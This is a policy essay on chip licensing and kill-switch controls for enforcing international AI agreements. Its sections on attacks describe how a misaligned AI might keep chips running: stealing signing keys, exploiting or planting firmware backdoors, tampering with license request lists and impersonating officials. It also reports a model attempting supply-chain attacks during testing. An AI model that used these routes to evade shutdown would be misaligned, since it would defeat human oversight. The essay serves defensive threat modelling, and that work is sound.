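Inspectors appear in seven of the eight proposals, mainly because they could start work now. Scher and colleagues expect it to take another two to five years to develop on-chip controls that can withstand a state cheating in secret. Fitting them to existing chips might then take a year or two, provided somebody had kept track of the chips. Until then, an owner could avoid a firmware control by not installing it. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace technology that isn't ready. Inspectors can count the chips in a building and set up cameras to check that they stay there.

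States can also take measurements outside the chip, which work regardless of who made it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* covers taps on network cables, power sensors and programs for whistleblowers, along with on-chip methods. Scher and Thiergart most favor limiting the connections between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together exchange huge amounts of data, whereas a model that answers questions sends out only text. If 128 chips had fast links to one another but only a slow link to everything else, they could serve users but not efficiently join a large training run.

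This method may not last. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* cites research from Google DeepMind in which chips trained a model about as well with a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between them.

Koopmanschap and Barten think monitoring a building is enough to control the chips inside it, because the operator can cut the power as a last resort. But the operator is subject to the host state's laws. If that state expels the inspectors and keeps the power on, other states will know something is wrong but be unable to stop the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their analysis does not cover what happens after someone detects a violation.

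A license matters most after the host state stops cooperating, but the host then has the chips to itself and can try to break the license control. Licenses and inspections therefore depend on each other. Inspectors can prevent tampering while they are in the building, and licenses can limit how the host uses the chips after the inspectors leave.

### Who would hold the signing keys

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would let either a national regulator or a treaty body issue licenses. For a treaty, this choice matters because whoever holds the licensing keys can use them to break the agreement or coerce others.

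If the exporting state held the keys to the chips it sells, the United States could stop American-designed chips abroad, but no foreign government could stop the chips in the United States. The US government could break the agreement whenever it liked, and it could threaten to shut down buyers' chips in disputes over trade or military bases as easily as in disputes over AI. This arrangement would suit export controls, but China would have little reason to accept it in a treaty.

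If each state holds the keys to its own chips, no state can use them to coerce another, but any state can break the agreement by continuing to sign licenses. A government could still use its keys to stop a misaligned AI or a company that ignored the limit. If the chips reported which licenses they had used, other states might also learn of a breach, and the system would then verify the agreement without enforcing it.

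An international body with sole control of the keys could stop any state's chips. A state could use covered chips to break the agreement only by deceiving the body or gaining control of it. The voting rules would determine which members could coerce others. If a majority could refuse a license, it could use that power against the minority, and if some members had a veto, the body could not act against them. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China appoint the head of the technical body, and each can veto its decisions. Smaller states would have to trust both powers not to use the body against them.

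Several states could also hold the keys jointly, as A and B do in the imagined agreement. Neither can use covered chips to break the limit without the other's signature, but each can coerce the other by refusing to sign. The threatened state can refuse in return, which should discourage frivolous threats, but the state that depends more on AI will suffer more. If five states held keys and any three could issue a license, it would take three states to stop another's chips, but three states could also license one another to break the agreement.

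Joint licensing seems the best of these arrangements for enforcing an agreement between rivals, because only it lets each side stop the other without trusting a third party. It is also safer than a pair of permanent kill switches, because chips without licenses work again when both sides resume signing. A false accusation therefore interrupts computing for days but leaves the hardware intact.

Military data centers would be the hardest to include. Scher and colleagues allow lighter inspection of sensitive sites, but few governments would let a rival decide each week whether their military computers keep running. If the agreement exempted those computers, a government could use them to break it.

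### Would licenses deter a race?

Suppose that B considers breaking the agreement with covered chips. Let *d* be the probability that A detects the breach in time, and *e* the probability that refusing licenses then stops B's chips before B has finished. B succeeds with probability

1 − *d* × *e*.

Without licenses or other enforcement, *e* is zero and B succeeds even if A sees everything. If *d* is 90 percent and *e* is 80 percent, B's chance of success falls to 28 percent. If *d* is only 30 percent, B's chance is 76 percent, even though the licenses work just as well. Licensing therefore adds little to an agreement with poor verification.

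B's decision also depends on what it stands to win and lose. If success is worth *G* to B and a failed attempt costs it *K*, cheating pays on average when

(1 − *d* × *e*) × *G* > *d* × *e* × *K*.

With *d* at 90 percent and *e* at 80 percent, B gains from cheating only if *G* is more than about 2.6 times *K*. A government that wanted a modest commercial lead would probably not risk it. A government that expected superintelligence to give it lasting military dominance might consider *G* far larger than that, in which case licenses alone would not deter it. If that government instead believed, as Scher and colleagues do, that superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone, it would not want to win the race.

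Even that last government might race out of fear that its rival already is. Licenses could do more to reduce this fear than to curb ambition. If A knows it can stop most of B's chips within a week or two, it risks less by slowing down first, and B can reason the same way about A. Each can then wait for evidence that the other is racing before abandoning the agreement.

Licenses could also start a different race, because a government that depended on a rival's signature would have a strong reason to make chips that didn't need one. Scher and colleagues would counter this by letting only members of the agreement buy AI chips and the machines that make them. That would be a strong incentive for most countries, but less so for China, which already makes its own AI chips.

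### Breakout

A state attempts a breakout when it tries to build a forbidden AI system before others can stop it. Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 in a training run sustains about 10^15 operations a second, which they call realistic but optimistic. A cluster of *N* chips then reaches a limit of *F* operations in

*T* = *F* / (*N* × 10^15) seconds.

| H100s | Time to 10^24 operations | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^27 |
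|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 days | 116 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 116 days |
| 1,000,000 | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 12 days |

Suppose B has 100,000 H100s in one data center, all with newly renewed one-week licenses, and switches them from serving customers to secret training. Even if A notices at once and stops signing licenses, the chips can perform another 6 × 10^25 operations before they stop. That is six times the limit in the imagined agreement and 60 times the limit Scher and colleagues propose, but 6 percent of the 10^27 that Miotti and Aguirre would allow. If A first gives B five days to explain itself, the total rises to about 10^26.

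A weekly license for the whole chip can therefore enforce a high limit much better than a low one. A chip that counted the operations in each job, as flexHEG would, could stop a job when it reached the limit. Slow connections between groups of chips would also help, because B would have to rewire its data center before it could train.

However, exceeding a limit does not immediately create a dangerous system. Scher and colleagues deliberately set their limit below the 3 × 10^24 operations used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024. If danger begins only at 10^27 operations, B could not reach that total in its last week of licensed computing with 100,000 chips, though with a million it would come close, at 6 × 10^26.

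B could run its chips for much longer if it found a way to remove the control. The other states would then have only as much time to respond as B needed to remove it. Dismantling all AI chips and the factories that make them would give much more warning. Scher and colleagues estimate that a state might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They accept a shorter warning because they want people to keep the benefits of existing AI.

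### Chips made at home

A state that makes its own chips can leave the control out of them, so the imagined agreement would need inspectors in chip factories as well as data centers. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, monitoring starts when a factory makes the processor and its memory and continues until the finished chip is in a declared data center. Any factory that inspectors cannot monitor has to stop making AI chips. The council can also limit annual production, so that no state builds up a large stock and then withdraws from the agreement.

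A 1987 treaty set a precedent for stationing inspectors at factories by allowing the United States and the Soviet Union to monitor designated former missile plants for 13 years. AI chips would be harder to check than missiles because their appearance does not reveal what they can do. Under joint licensing, each state would also need to be confident that the other's chips contained no hidden way around the license, so it would have to examine designs that companies and governments keep secret.

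Koopmanschap and Barten consider a covert factory for leading AI chips infeasible today. They point out that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the specialized memory, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. But China makes chips openly, and if it stayed outside the agreement, its factories could supply chips that nobody else could shut down.

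Scher and colleagues would control factory equipment more tightly than chips. An AI chip is typically useful for only a few years, but a factory can keep producing new ones long after its owner has left the agreement.

### Hidden data centers

Licenses help with hidden data centers because a covered chip that nobody has declared gets no license. But a license is tied to a chip, not a building, so B could declare 10,000 chips at one site, move them to a hidden one and forward their licenses every week. To prevent this, inspectors would have to count the chips regularly, or the chips would have to prove their location.

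Chips without the control present a greater danger, and they are harder to find at smaller sites. The 10-megawatt limit for reliable satellite detection, which corresponds to about 10,000 H100s, is based on one study. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Joshua Clymer's image classifier found every data center above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. They warn that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

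Cooling equipment is the most visible clue. A site with 10,000 H100s typically needs cooling towers or large water chillers, which look odd on a building of about 2,000 square meters. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket. With 100 chips, the whole installation fits in a 12-meter container, with no distinctive equipment outside.

Electricity records have a similar weakness. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 use more than 0.1 megawatts. Inspectors could visit every site in the first group, but visiting every site in the second would take much more work.

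All this assumes that no state hides its chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a state could conceivably conceal between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s in one place, although the upper end would be difficult. With 10,000 chips, it could exceed the imagined agreement's limit in 12 days, but it would need more than three years to reach 10^27 operations. It could also link several hidden sites, which gets easier as training needs less bandwidth.

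Better training methods make hidden sites more dangerous every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 120 in four years, few enough to fit into one or two containers. The draft therefore also bans research into more efficient training, but no chip license could enforce that ban.

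A cheating government would still have to keep its staff quiet. Scher and colleagues propose asylum for people who report secret data centers, and sales records can show where large numbers of chips went. States could agree on such measures much sooner than on licensing, since the measures require no new hardware.

### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China have started to talk about AI risks, but there is no public sign that they have discussed chip licenses. At a summit in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and to set up a separate channel for warnings about serious AI incidents. The White House did not say when the channel would start or which incidents it would cover, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

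In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the US-China dialogue on AI was under way. He expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. The article does not mention any discussion of training limits, inspections or on-chip controls.

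The experts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the two countries to arrange incident warnings but not broader rules for AI. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the September summit might already have achieved nearly as much as present relations allow. He believed the United States was ahead in AI, but China was close enough to think it could catch up.

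Scher and colleagues sketch a six-stage path to their treaty. The second stage includes secure communication between American and Chinese officials. The two governments would also tell each other every year where their data centers are and give advance notice of large training runs. They would test ways of monitoring chips only after that stage.

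## Attacks that keep chips running when they should stop

Licenses can halt a misaligned AI or enforce an agreement only if chips stop when their licenses run out. Two of the most detailed analyses of how attackers might prevent this cover human attackers but not AI systems. Petrie designed his thousands of security blocks to resist a secret billion-dollar project and, more ambitiously, a state openly trying to unlock its chips. Ansari considers companies, well-funded groups outside government, and states.

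A state that holds the chips can open them, experiment on them for years and ruin as many as it can afford. A misaligned AI normally has no physical access to the chips it runs on, and may have little time once people notice it. But it can search software for flaws continuously and contact many people at once, and it may have written part of the code it has to defeat. Each attacker can also gain some of the other's advantages, since a state can use AI to look for flaws and an AI can pay people to open a server or trick them into doing so.

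A state also needs more chips for a large training run than an AI needs to keep some copies of itself running. Petrie aims to prevent the unauthorized use of more than 10,000 chips, roughly what a state would want for such a run. A copy of a trillion-parameter model can run on 16 H100s, so an attack that is too slow or expensive to supply a training cluster might still keep some copies of an AI running.

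### Stolen signing keys

Someone who steals the authority's signing key can write valid licenses for every chip that accepts that key. Petrie acknowledges that this would "completely bypass" the off-switch. The chips would pass any inspection, because they would still check signatures correctly. The clearest sign of theft might be a chip that reports using more licenses than the authority has issued for it.

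The key that signs firmware is just as valuable. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, warns that a thief could use it to make altered firmware look legitimate, and that firmware could omit the license check. Under joint licensing, two states might divide control of the license key but leave the firmware key with the chip maker. The maker, or anyone who stole the firmware key, could then sign firmware that doesn't require a license, so dividing the license key would achieve little.

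Key holders can keep their keys under guard in hardware security modules, devices that sign messages without revealing the key. They can also require a quorum. If each of five keys has an independent 2 percent chance of theft in a given year, and a license needs three signatures, the chance that thieves get enough keys is

10 × 0.02^3 × 0.98^2 + 5 × 0.02^4 × 0.98 + 0.02^5 ≈ 0.00008,

or about 1 in 13,000. But suppose all five holders buy the same model of security module, and there is a 1 percent chance that an attacker finds a flaw in it that exposes the keys. The risk then rises to about 1 percent, 130 times as high.

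Recovering from the theft of a signing key would be easier with the 2024 firmware design, because the chip maker could replace the regulator's public key with a firmware update. The 2025 design builds the public key into the circuit so that nobody can substitute another, but this also means a stolen signing key would work for as long as the chips do. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage.

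The firmware design also makes it easier to protect the key from an AI. A million chips on weekly licenses need fewer than two signatures a second on average, so the authority could sign them in batches on a computer with no network connection. With 10,000 blocks on each chip, the same schedule would take about 16,500 signatures a second, so the signing computers would probably need a connection. An intruder who took over the computers around a security module might be unable to copy the key but could still request signatures until someone noticed.

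A state has other ways to get a key, such as bribery and espionage. If the key holder is on its territory, it may be able to demand the key by law.

### Flaws in firmware

A flaw in the firmware might let an attacker skip the license check without touching the chip. Once the attacker finds the flaw, the same method works on every chip running that firmware version and takes almost no effort to repeat.

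Personal computers provide a precedent. The security firm Binarly (2026) describes a flawed program, signed by Microsoft, that attackers could use to bypass secure boot on any device that trusted the signing key. Microsoft responded by adding 14 entries to the list of programs that secure boot must reject.

A chip maker could also block a flawed version, but only on chips that receive the update. The authority could press ordinary owners to update by refusing new licenses to chips that had not, but this would not affect an attacker who had already used the flaw to escape the license check.

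Petrie leaves part of this problem open. He notes that attackers might use the chip in a way that avoids the usage checks, or might disable the mechanism that halts it. Defenses against the second attack, he says, will depend on how the maker builds that mechanism. He recommends testing by outside auditors and researchers, because chip makers may care more about low cost and avoiding disruption to customers than about security.

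Engineers can also use formal verification, which checks mathematically that a program meets a precise specification. *A Case Study in Firmware Verification* (2026) applies it to the firmware that isolates Intel's confidential virtual machines. But the method covers only what the specification describes. The TEE.fail attack got around Intel's protections by recording data on the memory connection, which correct firmware could not have prevented.

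Firmware flaws suit an AI attacker particularly well because it can look for them without physical access and may have had a chance to plant them. Petrie warns that an attacker might get a chip maker's employee to insert a backdoor, a hidden way around the control. An AI that writes firmware for the company has much the same opportunity. If the company also uses that AI to review the code, the review will provide little protection.

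### Tampering with the chip

An attacker with physical access can disturb a chip so that it makes an error during a license check, measure its power use to learn secrets, or edit its circuits. Ansari thinks well-funded private groups could carry out the first two attacks with commercial tools. Circuit editing needs a specialized laboratory of the kind a state may have, and he considers editing thousands of chips one at a time economically implausible.

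Ansari also doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough for a security block once designers add protection against these attacks. The objection seems manageable. If each block needed twice as many transistors, 10,000 blocks would still use only 1 percent of an H100's transistors. The main version of the block also stores only a public key, so it holds no secret that an attacker could learn from its power use. The extra protection would matter more for blocks that share a secret with the authority, though every version would need some defense against errors that an attacker causes deliberately.

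For states, Ansari recommends aiming for hardware that reveals tampering rather than hardware that prevents it. International nuclear inspections work similarly. This could deter a government that wants to cheat in secret and remain in an agreement, but it would do little against one that had already expelled the inspectors. O'Gara and colleagues make the same distinction between covert attackers, who want to avoid being caught, and open attackers, who don't care. A misaligned AI whose escape is already known would probably be an open attacker, so evidence of tampering would not deter it.

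### Compromise during design or manufacture

A hidden change to a chip's design affects every chip made from that design, so Ansari considers it a more serious threat from states than tampering with finished chips. Mainly states with influence over the designers or factories could make such a change.

Petrie proposes auditing the final design, then taking apart a random sample of finished chips and photographing their circuits to compare them with that design. If a factory has altered 1 percent of the chips, a sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one altered chip. The inspectors would still have to recognize the alteration among billions of transistors. The comparison would also miss a backdoor that someone had put into the approved design, because every chip would match it.

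An AI that helps design chips could in principle plant such a change, but it would have to act years before the chips were in wide use. Attacking the software supply chain would be faster, because firmware and licensing services may include components that outsiders maintain. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports attempts of this kind by OpenAI's most capable released model.

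### Deceiving whoever approves the licenses

An attacker does not need to steal the authority's key if it can get the authority to approve a false request. Petrie points out that smugglers would have to file false license applications. A state training a forbidden model could claim that its chips were answering customers' questions.

A misaligned AI that had secretly taken over a company's servers might not need to deceive anyone directly to keep the chips running, because the company would renew its licenses as usual.

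Keeping the signing key offline does not stop an attacker from getting licenses signed for chips that should shut down. Staff have to bring a list of requests to the signing machine, and the list probably comes from networked computers. If an AI altered the list, the key holder would sign licenses for the wrong chips. Requiring a quorum of signers helps only if they check the evidence independently. If five regulators all rely on one database, an attacker who alters it may get all five signatures.

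During an emergency, an AI could also impersonate officials or persuade them that the alarm was false. Key holders could reduce this risk by confirming unusual requests in person or through a separate communication system, but this would slow decisions.

### Why a design can stop one attacker but not the other

| Attack | State that holds the chips | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing a signing key | Can use spies, bribes or legal pressure | Can attack connected machines, but needs help to reach an offline key |
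| Finding a firmware flaw | Can study its own chips for years | Can search quickly and without physical access |
| Tampering with chips | Has laboratories and spare chips | Needs people or robots |
| Compromising design or manufacture | Needs influence over designers or factories | Needs a role in writing the design or firmware |
| Deceiving the authority | Can make false declarations | Can use a legitimate owner's accounts or impersonate people |

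If chips in data centers with honest owners use the 2024 firmware license, and the signing key is kept on a disconnected computer, a misaligned AI could not reach the key over a network or open the chips. It would need to find a firmware flaw or deceive somebody. A state could take the same chips to its own laboratory, where it might have to defeat only one check.

The 2025 design, with thousands of blocks and an automated signing service, has the opposite weakness. A state would find it very hard to alter the chips in large numbers, but an AI could attack the signing service without altering any chips.

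### What current AI systems can do

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks without human help. One test uses a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. A full attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that people would need about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models process.

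In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model was the first to finish the attack, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version finished the attack in six of ten attempts. This version was also the first model to finish a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts.

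Ten attempts is a small sample. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, luck alone would give the newer one a lead at least this large nearly one time in five. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely.

AISI also measures how long a cyber task can take a human before models' success rate falls below 80 percent. In February it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since exceeded that rate. CNAS gave a range of 18 months to four years for developing on-chip controls. At the February rate, the task length would grow 14-fold in 18 months and nearly 1,200-fold in four years. AISI does not present the trend as a forecast, but a control that withstands today's models may face far more capable ones by the time it is ready.

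In September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says a model qualifies if it meets either of two conditions:

- Without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and develop working attacks that use them.
- Given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish.

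In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a browser's sandbox, the isolated area meant to contain malicious web content, and ran commands on the computer. It also combined several flaws in a well-defended operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

The security company Irregular tested Astra in cooperation with OpenAI. The main test, described in Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, uses real phones, databases, online services and networks with their normal defenses and no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. It solved none in the hardest category and successfully attacked no fully hardened target. On separate tests of evasion, it scored 52 percent, compared with 51 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The lack of progress on evasion is somewhat reassuring, because an AI that broke into a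 licensing authority might have to stay undetected for days.

The results from OpenAI and Irregular are compatible, because even well-defended systems differ greatly in how well they are defended. A public browser has to open files from strangers, while a signing service could accept only one kind of short message, which would give an attacker far fewer ways to attack it.

### What the tests leave out

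None of these results involved an attack on an AI chip's firmware or on an offline signing key. Attackers can run as many copies of a browser as they like, and some browsers' code is public, whereas much of a chip's firmware is secret, and a failed attack might crash the chip that the AI is using. But because the firmware is secret, fewer outside researchers have looked for flaws in it. Success against browsers makes success against chip firmware more plausible, but it doesn't provide a reliable estimate of how likely that is.

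To use a key kept on a disconnected computer, an attacker who has broken into the network would also need help from an insider, a device compromised before delivery, or a way to get false requests signed. The tests did not measure whether a model could persuade a key holder to help.

AISI's simulated networks also have no active defenders, and a model loses nothing by setting off alarms. That was still true when AISI published further results in July. If an attack succeeds 30 percent of the time and failure has no cost, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is

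1 − 0.7^10 ≈ 97 percent.

A licensing authority might disconnect its signing service after the first failed attempt, leaving the attacker with only the original 30 percent chance. That chance would probably be lower against a target with defenders.

The tests may understate what the models can do in practice. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached its token limit, and a misaligned AI with access to a data center could use many more tokens. States and private groups can also use AI to search for flaws. AISI reports that freely downloadable models trailed the best models on cyber tasks by six to ten months in 2025 and have since narrowed the gap.

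### Thousands of blocks and one shared flaw

Computer security usually favors the attacker, who needs to succeed only once. Petrie argues that putting thousands of security blocks on a chip would reverse this advantage, because an attacker would have to defeat every block without damaging the chip.

The argument is persuasive for physical tampering. Imagine an attacker whose circuit edits each work 99.9 percent of the time and otherwise ruin the chip. The chance of completing 10,000 edits is

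0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.000045,

or about one chip in 22,000. Elsewhere in the paper, Petrie says that an attacker would need to disable only a majority of the blocks. That would take about 5,000 edits and succeed on about one chip in 150, so the attacker would need 1.5 million chips to get 10,000 working ones. At one edit a minute, 100 machines running nonstop would take about 28 years, even if they abandoned each ruined chip immediately.

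This calculation assumes that defeating one block does not make the next one any easier. But if the blocks are copies of one circuit, a design flaw will be present in all of them. Let *c* be the chance that the design has a flaw an attacker can use, *s* the chance of defeating one block physically, and *N* the number of blocks the attacker has to defeat. The chance of unlocking a chip is then

*c* + (1 − *c*) × *s*^*N*.

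Adding blocks reduces only the second term. If *c* is 5 percent, the chance of defeat is at least 5 percent whether the chip has 10,000 blocks or 10 million.

Petrie would limit this danger by mixing several kinds of block on each chip. Suppose a chip has four designs in equal numbers, each with an independent 5 percent chance of a usable flaw. The chance that all four have such a flaw is about 1 in 160,000. If an attacker needs to defeat only three of the four, the chance is about 1 in 2,000, compared with 1 in 20 for a single design.

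But the designs would not be fully independent. The same engineers, design software or factory might introduce the same mistake into several of them. All the blocks would probably share the chip's power supply, so Petrie suggests varying the timing of their checks to keep one disturbance from affecting them all. He also suggests auditing the chip's layout for routes that let a computation avoid every block.

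All the blocks also depend on the authority that issues the licenses. Even blocks without cryptography need it to hold a copy of their secret bits. An attacker who controlled the whole licensing service could get valid licenses for every kind of block. Petrie treats key theft as a separate problem with separate defenses. But a misaligned AI would probably find the licensing service easier to attack than the chips, and the blocks protect least against that kind of attack.

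### Whether a broken control is worse than none

An on-chip control with these weaknesses could leave people less safe than having no control if they take fewer other precautions because of it. They might do so, because part of the appeal of on-chip controls is that they could replace other restrictions. If people take the same precautions as they would have without the control, they lose nothing when an attacker defeats it, because the chips would have kept running anyway.

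Petrie suggests that chip makers might adopt licensing if it let them sell to customers that export rules now exclude. O'Gara and colleagues describe a similar incentive. If a chip could prove its location and the authority could deactivate it in a prohibited country, the United States might not need to extend export controls to countries that smugglers use as intermediaries. If the on-chip control then failed, some buyers would have working chips they could not otherwise have bought.

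A developer that expected to be able to stop the chips might test a dangerous model with weaker containment. A state might slow its own AI development because it trusted licenses that its rival had secretly disabled. Ansari warns that a "false sense of security" could also delay work on stronger protections.

Suppose existing safeguards would prevent a particular disaster with probability *a*. After adding an on-chip control, governments relax those safeguards, and their chance of success falls to *b*. If the control independently stops a fraction *r* of the disasters that get past them, the chance of disaster changes from 1 − *a* to (1 − *b*)(1 − *r*). Adding the control makes a disaster more likely if

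*r* < (*a* − *b*) / (1 − *b*).

If *a* is 90 percent and *b* is 70 percent, the control has to work at least two-thirds of the time to make up for the relaxed safeguards. If it works half the time, the chance of disaster rises from 10 to 15 percent. If governments don't relax any safeguards, *a* equals *b* and even an unreliable control helps.

The value of *r* also depends on the attacker. A control might stop nearly every smuggler but almost never stop a state with a good laboratory. A government that relaxed its export rules because the control stopped smugglers could increase the danger from such states.

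O'Gara and colleagues expect governments to demand extremely high confidence before rolling back export controls, and to keep several layers of defense. That caution would prevent much of the harm, but it would remove some of the commercial reward that might persuade chip makers to cooperate. Governments could start by relaxing only the safeguards they can quickly restore, such as extra inspections. If the on-chip control failed, they could tighten inspections again within weeks of finding out, but they could not easily recover 100,000 chips already exported.

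## Attacks that stop chips when they should run

An attack that defeats a license leaves a chip running as it would have without one, but an attack that uses the license to stop a chip does a new kind of harm, which is possible only because the chip has the control. The victims are also likely to be owners who followed the rules, since smuggled chips without the control would keep working.

Saboteurs can already stop chips by cutting a data center's power, or by stealing a chip maker's firmware key and signing an update that makes chips useless. But a power cut affects one building at a time, and owners usually decide when to install firmware updates. A licensing system would make millions of chips in many countries depend on regular messages from one authority, so a single successful attack could stop them all. One goal of Petrie's 2025 design is that nobody can use the security blocks to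 prevent legitimate work.

### How a false shutdown could happen

If an attacker destroyed every copy of the key that signs licenses, no chip could renew its license, and all of them would stop within one license period. Petrie warns that this would permanently disable the chips, which is true of his 2025 design because nobody can replace its built-in public key. In his 2024 design, a firmware update could replace the key, although the chips might be idle until their owners installed it. In a system that relied on stop commands instead, the chips would keep running and the authority could no longer stop them.

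A quorum can make this attack easier. If *n* parties each hold a key and *q* of them must sign, a thief needs *q* keys to write licenses, but a saboteur can block all licenses by destroying

*n* − *q* + 1

of them. When three of five holders must sign, both attacks require three keys. When two states must both sign, a thief needs both keys, but the loss of either one stops every chip. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups of the keys in several places. Encryption makes a stolen backup useless to a thief, but the holders then also have to protect whatever decrypts it from destruction.

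An attacker could cause a temporary shutdown by flooding the licensing service with traffic or wiping its computers. If renewals are evenly spread and chips hold no spare licenses, a 12-hour outage would stop half the chips on one-day licenses but only about 7 percent of those on one-week licenses.

In Petrie's 2025 design, a chip loses its whole allowance when it loses power, so longer licenses give less protection. An intruder who had taken over a data center's management software could block new licenses and then switch the servers off and on. Every chip in the building would stop, even if it had renewed its license an hour earlier. Petrie also suggests circuits that reset the allowance when they detect someone disturbing the chip's voltage. If these circuits were too sensitive, an unstable power supply might trigger them by accident.

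Stolen keys are more dangerous in a system with stop commands. Petrie's designs have none, so a thief with the licensing key can keep chips running but cannot use the key to stop them. If chips obeyed stop commands, a thief with the key for those commands could halt every chip within reach in seconds. Someone without the key might trick the authority into sending a genuine command, for example by planting evidence that a misaligned AI was running in a competitor's data center. An attacker could use the same trick to get an authority to refuse licenses, but the competitor would have until its current licenses ran out to show that the evidence was false.

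A malicious or faulty firmware update could stop chips under either system, for instance by rejecting genuine licenses or halting the chip. Owners normally fix a bad update by reinstalling the previous version. Rollback protection prevents this once the owner has raised the chip's minimum version, so the owner would have to wait for the maker to sign a corrected update. The updates that flexHEG would require, perhaps every three months, would also limit how long owners could wait to see whether a new version worked for others.

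A regulator or government that legitimately controls the keys can coerce a rival by refusing to renew its licenses until it gives way in a dispute over something else. It can target particular chips and blame the delay on paperwork or a technical fault. Better security for the keys would not prevent this, because the key holder would be using the system as designed.

| Cause | Expiring licenses | Stop commands |
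|---|---|---|
| Someone destroys the signing key | Chips stop as licenses run out | Chips keep running |
| Someone blocks messages from the authority | Chips stop if the outage outlasts their licenses | Chips keep running |
| Someone steals the signing key | Chips can run without permission | The thief can stop any chip within reach |
| The maker's update is faulty or malicious | Chips may stop | Chips may stop |
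| The key holder uses coercion | Chips stop as licenses run out | Chips within reach stop in seconds |

A system that used both methods would have the weaknesses in both columns.

### The attack on Viasat's modems

On February 24, 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, an intruder knocked tens of thousands of satellite modems off a network owned by the American company Viasat. According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), the intruder got in through a misconfigured remote-access device, moved to the part of the network that managed the modems, and sent legitimate management commands to many of them at once. The commands overwrote data the modems needed to connect, and large numbers dropped off the network over about 45 minutes.

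The attack disconnected most of the active modems in Ukraine on that part of the network. The military and government agencies used some of them, according to CCDCOE's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, an account from a NATO-associated cyber defense center. Most of the affected customers were elsewhere in Europe. In Germany, operators lost remote control of 5,800 wind turbines.

The commands did not permanently damage the modems, and a factory reset could restore them. But remote updates could not repair every modem quickly enough, so Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements by March 30, almost five weeks after the attack.

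The incident is a close precedent for an attack on stop commands. The intruder used a system built for routine management, struck at the start of an invasion, and disrupted customers in countries that were not at war. An authority that kept its signing key offline would be better protected, since an intruder on its network could not sign a stop command. If chips relied on expiring licenses instead, the intruder would have no stop command to send and could stop most chips only by keeping the licensing service down for days.

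Recovery might also be easier with chips than it was with Viasat's modems, because a chip that has stopped for lack of a license needs only a new license. The worst case would be an attack that physically ruined chips, for instance by finding a way to trigger flexHEG's anti-tampering fuses remotely. Viasat could send its customers new modems, but ruined AI chips would be harder to replace because nobody keeps a million spares.

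### The CrowdStrike update

The American security company CrowdStrike caused a much larger outage by accident. Its software monitors computers for signs of attack and receives frequent updates about new threats. At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, the company released a faulty update that crashed Windows computers. It withdrew the update 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). By then, about 8.5 million computers had crashed, as ABC News' *Crowdstrike blames update for letting bad data slip through* reports.

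Withdrawing the update protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair the rest. About 99 percent of the affected software was running again by July 29, ten days after the release, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024).

CrowdStrike had a program that checked updates before release, but a bug in the checker let the faulty file through. The company had also tested this type of update in March and released four of them without trouble. Customers could delay CrowdStrike's main software releases but not these smaller updates. Afterward, the company said it would release the smaller updates in stages and give customers more control over when to install them.

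The faulty file contained data, not program code. A license is also a small data file, and even a correctly signed one could contain an error that crashes the firmware reading it. An authority that issued licenses every week would have many chances to make such a mistake.

However, most chips would not receive the faulty license at once. With one-week licenses and evenly spread renewals, the share of chips that renewed during a 78-minute mistake would be

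78 / (7 × 24 × 60) ≈ 0.8 percent,

or about 7,700 out of a million. If the authority noticed the failures and stopped issuing licenses, the other chips would have time left for it to correct the error. Spreading out renewals would not help against a firmware bug that was already on every chip and took effect on a particular date.

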